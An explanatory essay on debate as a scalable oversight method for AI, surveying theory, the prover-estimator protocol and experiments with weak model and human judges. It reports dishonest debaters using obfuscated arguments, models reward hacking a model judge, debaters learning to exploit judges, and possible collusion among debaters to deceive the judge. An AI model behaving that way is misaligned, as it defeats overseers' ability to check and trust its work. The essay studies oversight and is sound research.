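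A debate can be short because it follows only one line of the argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. She splits it again, and after 20 splits a single number remains. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether one number is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that, for any problem a debate of manageable length can settle, the number of checks the judge must make grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

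### Narrowing a dispute about code

Suppose one debater claims that the login page is safe, and the other claims that it lets strangers in.

1. The critic claims that the page accepts an empty password for customers who have never set one.
2. The author traces the code for that case and says that the library function for comparing passwords rejects empty values.
3. The critic denies that the function does this.
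4. The author quotes the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the documentation describes a newer version than the one on the shop's server.

The judge can now look up the version number, or run the function once with two empty values, without reading the whole change. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dispute over a large pull request, which also depends on a library's version.

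The critic wins this debate because it has located the fault and steers the argument towards it. The third premise is much less plausible when the critic has detected that something is wrong but hasn't located it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on debates about physics problems with people as both debaters and judges. They chose judges who reasoned well but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the meaning of their words partway through, so the researchers changed the rules. For example, a debater could question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate. (With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part stood in for the copy.)

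The new rules didn't stop what the researchers call *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with an error that neither side can locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A quick test shows the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is, because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of those two statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

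Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognize that particular trick. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an equally confusing argument for every physics question they studied, and these arguments looked much like honest ones.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater knows which. If the judge checks one step at random, the chance of finding the flaw is one in 1,000. Splitting the argument in half no longer helps, because the critic has to guess which half is wrong. The critic would need ten correct guesses in a row to reach the flaw, and the chance of that is one in 1,024. For an even chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 500 steps, and debate is meant to spare the judge that much checking.

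The judge can't side with a critic just for insisting that an argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. A few spot checks will look the same whether all 1,000 steps are right or only 999 are. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favor the honest side, a standard that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

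Tests partly solve this problem for software. If the author claims that a change is safe, a failing test refutes the claim even if nobody knows which line is at fault. The problem remains when neither debater can find an input that makes the program fail.

### Prover-estimator debate

One remedy is to make a debater write out the entire argument and explain every step to the judge. For a large pull request, this would mean documenting all the code in detail. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a person can check may be far too long to write, even if the model's own computation was short.

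Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the critic has to do. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims. The critic, now called the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each one is true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. If the prover got the direction right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error.

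In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator can judge the conclusion false and still assign each step a 99.9% probability of being true. These estimates are consistent because it expects exactly one false step. The prover can pick a step and object that 99.9% is too low. The objection will nearly always be right, but the estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing. It could gain more by pointing to the false step, but it can't identify that step either, so the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

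An honest prover also has to be able to win, which requires two assumptions. One is that it can correctly answer every smaller claim it makes. The other is *stability*, which means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

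Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. If two of the eight are flawed and actually show no effect, a majority no longer supports the drug. In the worst case, exactly two of the eight, chosen at random, are flawed every time. Each of the eight is then wrong a quarter of the time, but the conclusion always fails, so *ρ* is 4. In the 1,000-step argument, one false step is enough to make the conclusion fail. Each step can be wrong just 0.1% of the time and the conclusion can still fail every time, so *ρ* is 1,000.

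The method therefore suits conclusions with plenty of overlapping support, such as a code change with many separate tests, but it can reject a valid proof in which every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the method's protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability.

Stability also determines how fast debaters could learn. Take an argument with three levels and ten parts at each, which makes 1,000 claims at the bottom. If one of those claims is false and the critic picks parts at random, about one debate in 1,000 exposes it. With *ρ* = 4, training gets a useful signal after roughly 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64, debates, ignoring constant factors. But the amount of computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of parts at each level. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

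The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it uses the correct answers, so training would have to find one another way. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou implemented the method with language models and reinforcement learning. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but still describe the outcome as a misalignment of incentives.

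### When the debaters have seen more than the judge

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, one player claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

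Later experiments used text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, so some of the benefit came from giving the judge access to the evidence.

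The choice of comparison can make debate look better than it is. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) notes that a judge who answers alone has less information than one who has heard a debate about a hidden text. Consultancy can also be an unfair comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several experiments in which consultancy did worse than debate, but the consultant in those experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

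In code review, a developer can usually give the judge access to the code. Whether debate helps a judge who sees everything but reasons less well than the debaters therefore matters more than whether it helps a judge who lacks information.

### When the judge only reasons less well

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, debate improved on consultancy by less than in the hidden-text experiments, or not at all. Debate also didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

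Elasky and colleagues ran a newer test in which a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic using the same model then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison, the solver defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. The last column shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions so that a judge can't do well by approving everything.

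| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

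Of these results, only the first three gains are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, typically because the critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail.

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings. In the successful ones, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. But a critic can also make a weak judge less careful, as happened with the GPT-OSS judge. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, it had done its own checking 82% of the time without a critic and only 31% of the time with one.

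Five pairings are too few to establish the cause. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and placed more emphasis on the judge's own ability, which they say must be above a certain level for debate to help.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers left out the later replies, judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Debate can therefore be run with less computation, but the complexity argument depends on narrowing a dispute over many rounds, which these problems apparently didn't need.

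The weakest judges may do better when the models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two stronger models worked through their disagreement together before the judge decided. This beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge, but did 2.8% to 3.7% worse than debate with stronger judges. The results come from a single pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

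### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy version, there was no real change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

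The gain is encouraging, but the final score is low for a choice between two answers. The first score may have been below chance because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the topic. The percentages correspond to 38 and 53 people out of 92. With a group of that size, 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so people who had read a debate may have done little better than guessing.

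Combining judges seemed to help. When groups cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but its statistical test doesn't support this. Model judges had mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

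### Judges who reward the wrong thing

Training for debate rewards whatever convinces the judge, which may be a confident tone or a claim the judge already believed. Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start and suggested using several judges or training people to judge better. They also pointed out that a debater can expose the other's tricks.

Some evidence suggests that this last safeguard works. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton et al., 2026) describes models trained to solve mathematics problems with rewards from a model judge. Without debate, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to give answers that the judge scored highly even when they were wrong. With debate, scores and accuracy rose together.

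In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, the researchers had debaters make several attempts and kept the one the judge preferred, without retraining the debaters. When this produced answers that fooled the judge, adding rounds of debate reduced the problem. Later replies may therefore matter more when debaters are under pressure to win than they did in Elasky and colleagues' test. But the protection is incomplete. In a 2026 experiment cited by Carro and colleagues, training raised accuracy in mathematics while the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

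### Faults that neither debater raises

The judge decides only what the debaters dispute. If both debaters wrongly assume that every customer has a different email address, they may argue only about empty passwords. The judge could then settle that question correctly and still approve a faulty page.

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues want debaters of about equal strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. The easiest way to match their strength is to use two copies of one model. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, and pairing different models risks an uneven match.

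Many experiments can't detect this problem because they assign one debater the correct answer, so somebody always defends it. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree with a wrong solution, which is closer to real use. But in all five pairings, the debaters and the judge came from the same family of models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* raises the possibility that a critic from the same family may miss the same errors as the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) raises a more distant worry that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

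### Questions with no decisive line

Some disagreements can't be settled by checking a line of code, a version number or a test result. For example, the debaters might disagree about whether to keep passwords in the shop's existing customer table or in a new one. Using the existing table is simpler now, but a separate one may be easier to change later.

Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the considerations and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work well when the considerations can be added together, and are less sure about other cases. They also want the judge to reward a debater who shows that the question can't be settled in the time available.

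An expert may also be right for reasons that are hard to put into steps. An engineer who has maintained many shops might sense from experience, rather than from any one fact, that the single table will cause trouble. Barnes and Christiano think debate is poorly suited to passing on this kind of knowledge, because the judge can check only the steps. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will help with open-ended work such as planning experiments, but tested them only on problems with known answers.

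A debate about the tables could still settle some smaller questions, such as how many other programs read the customer table and whether any of them would break. The shop's owner would then have to weigh a simpler page today against an easier change in two years.
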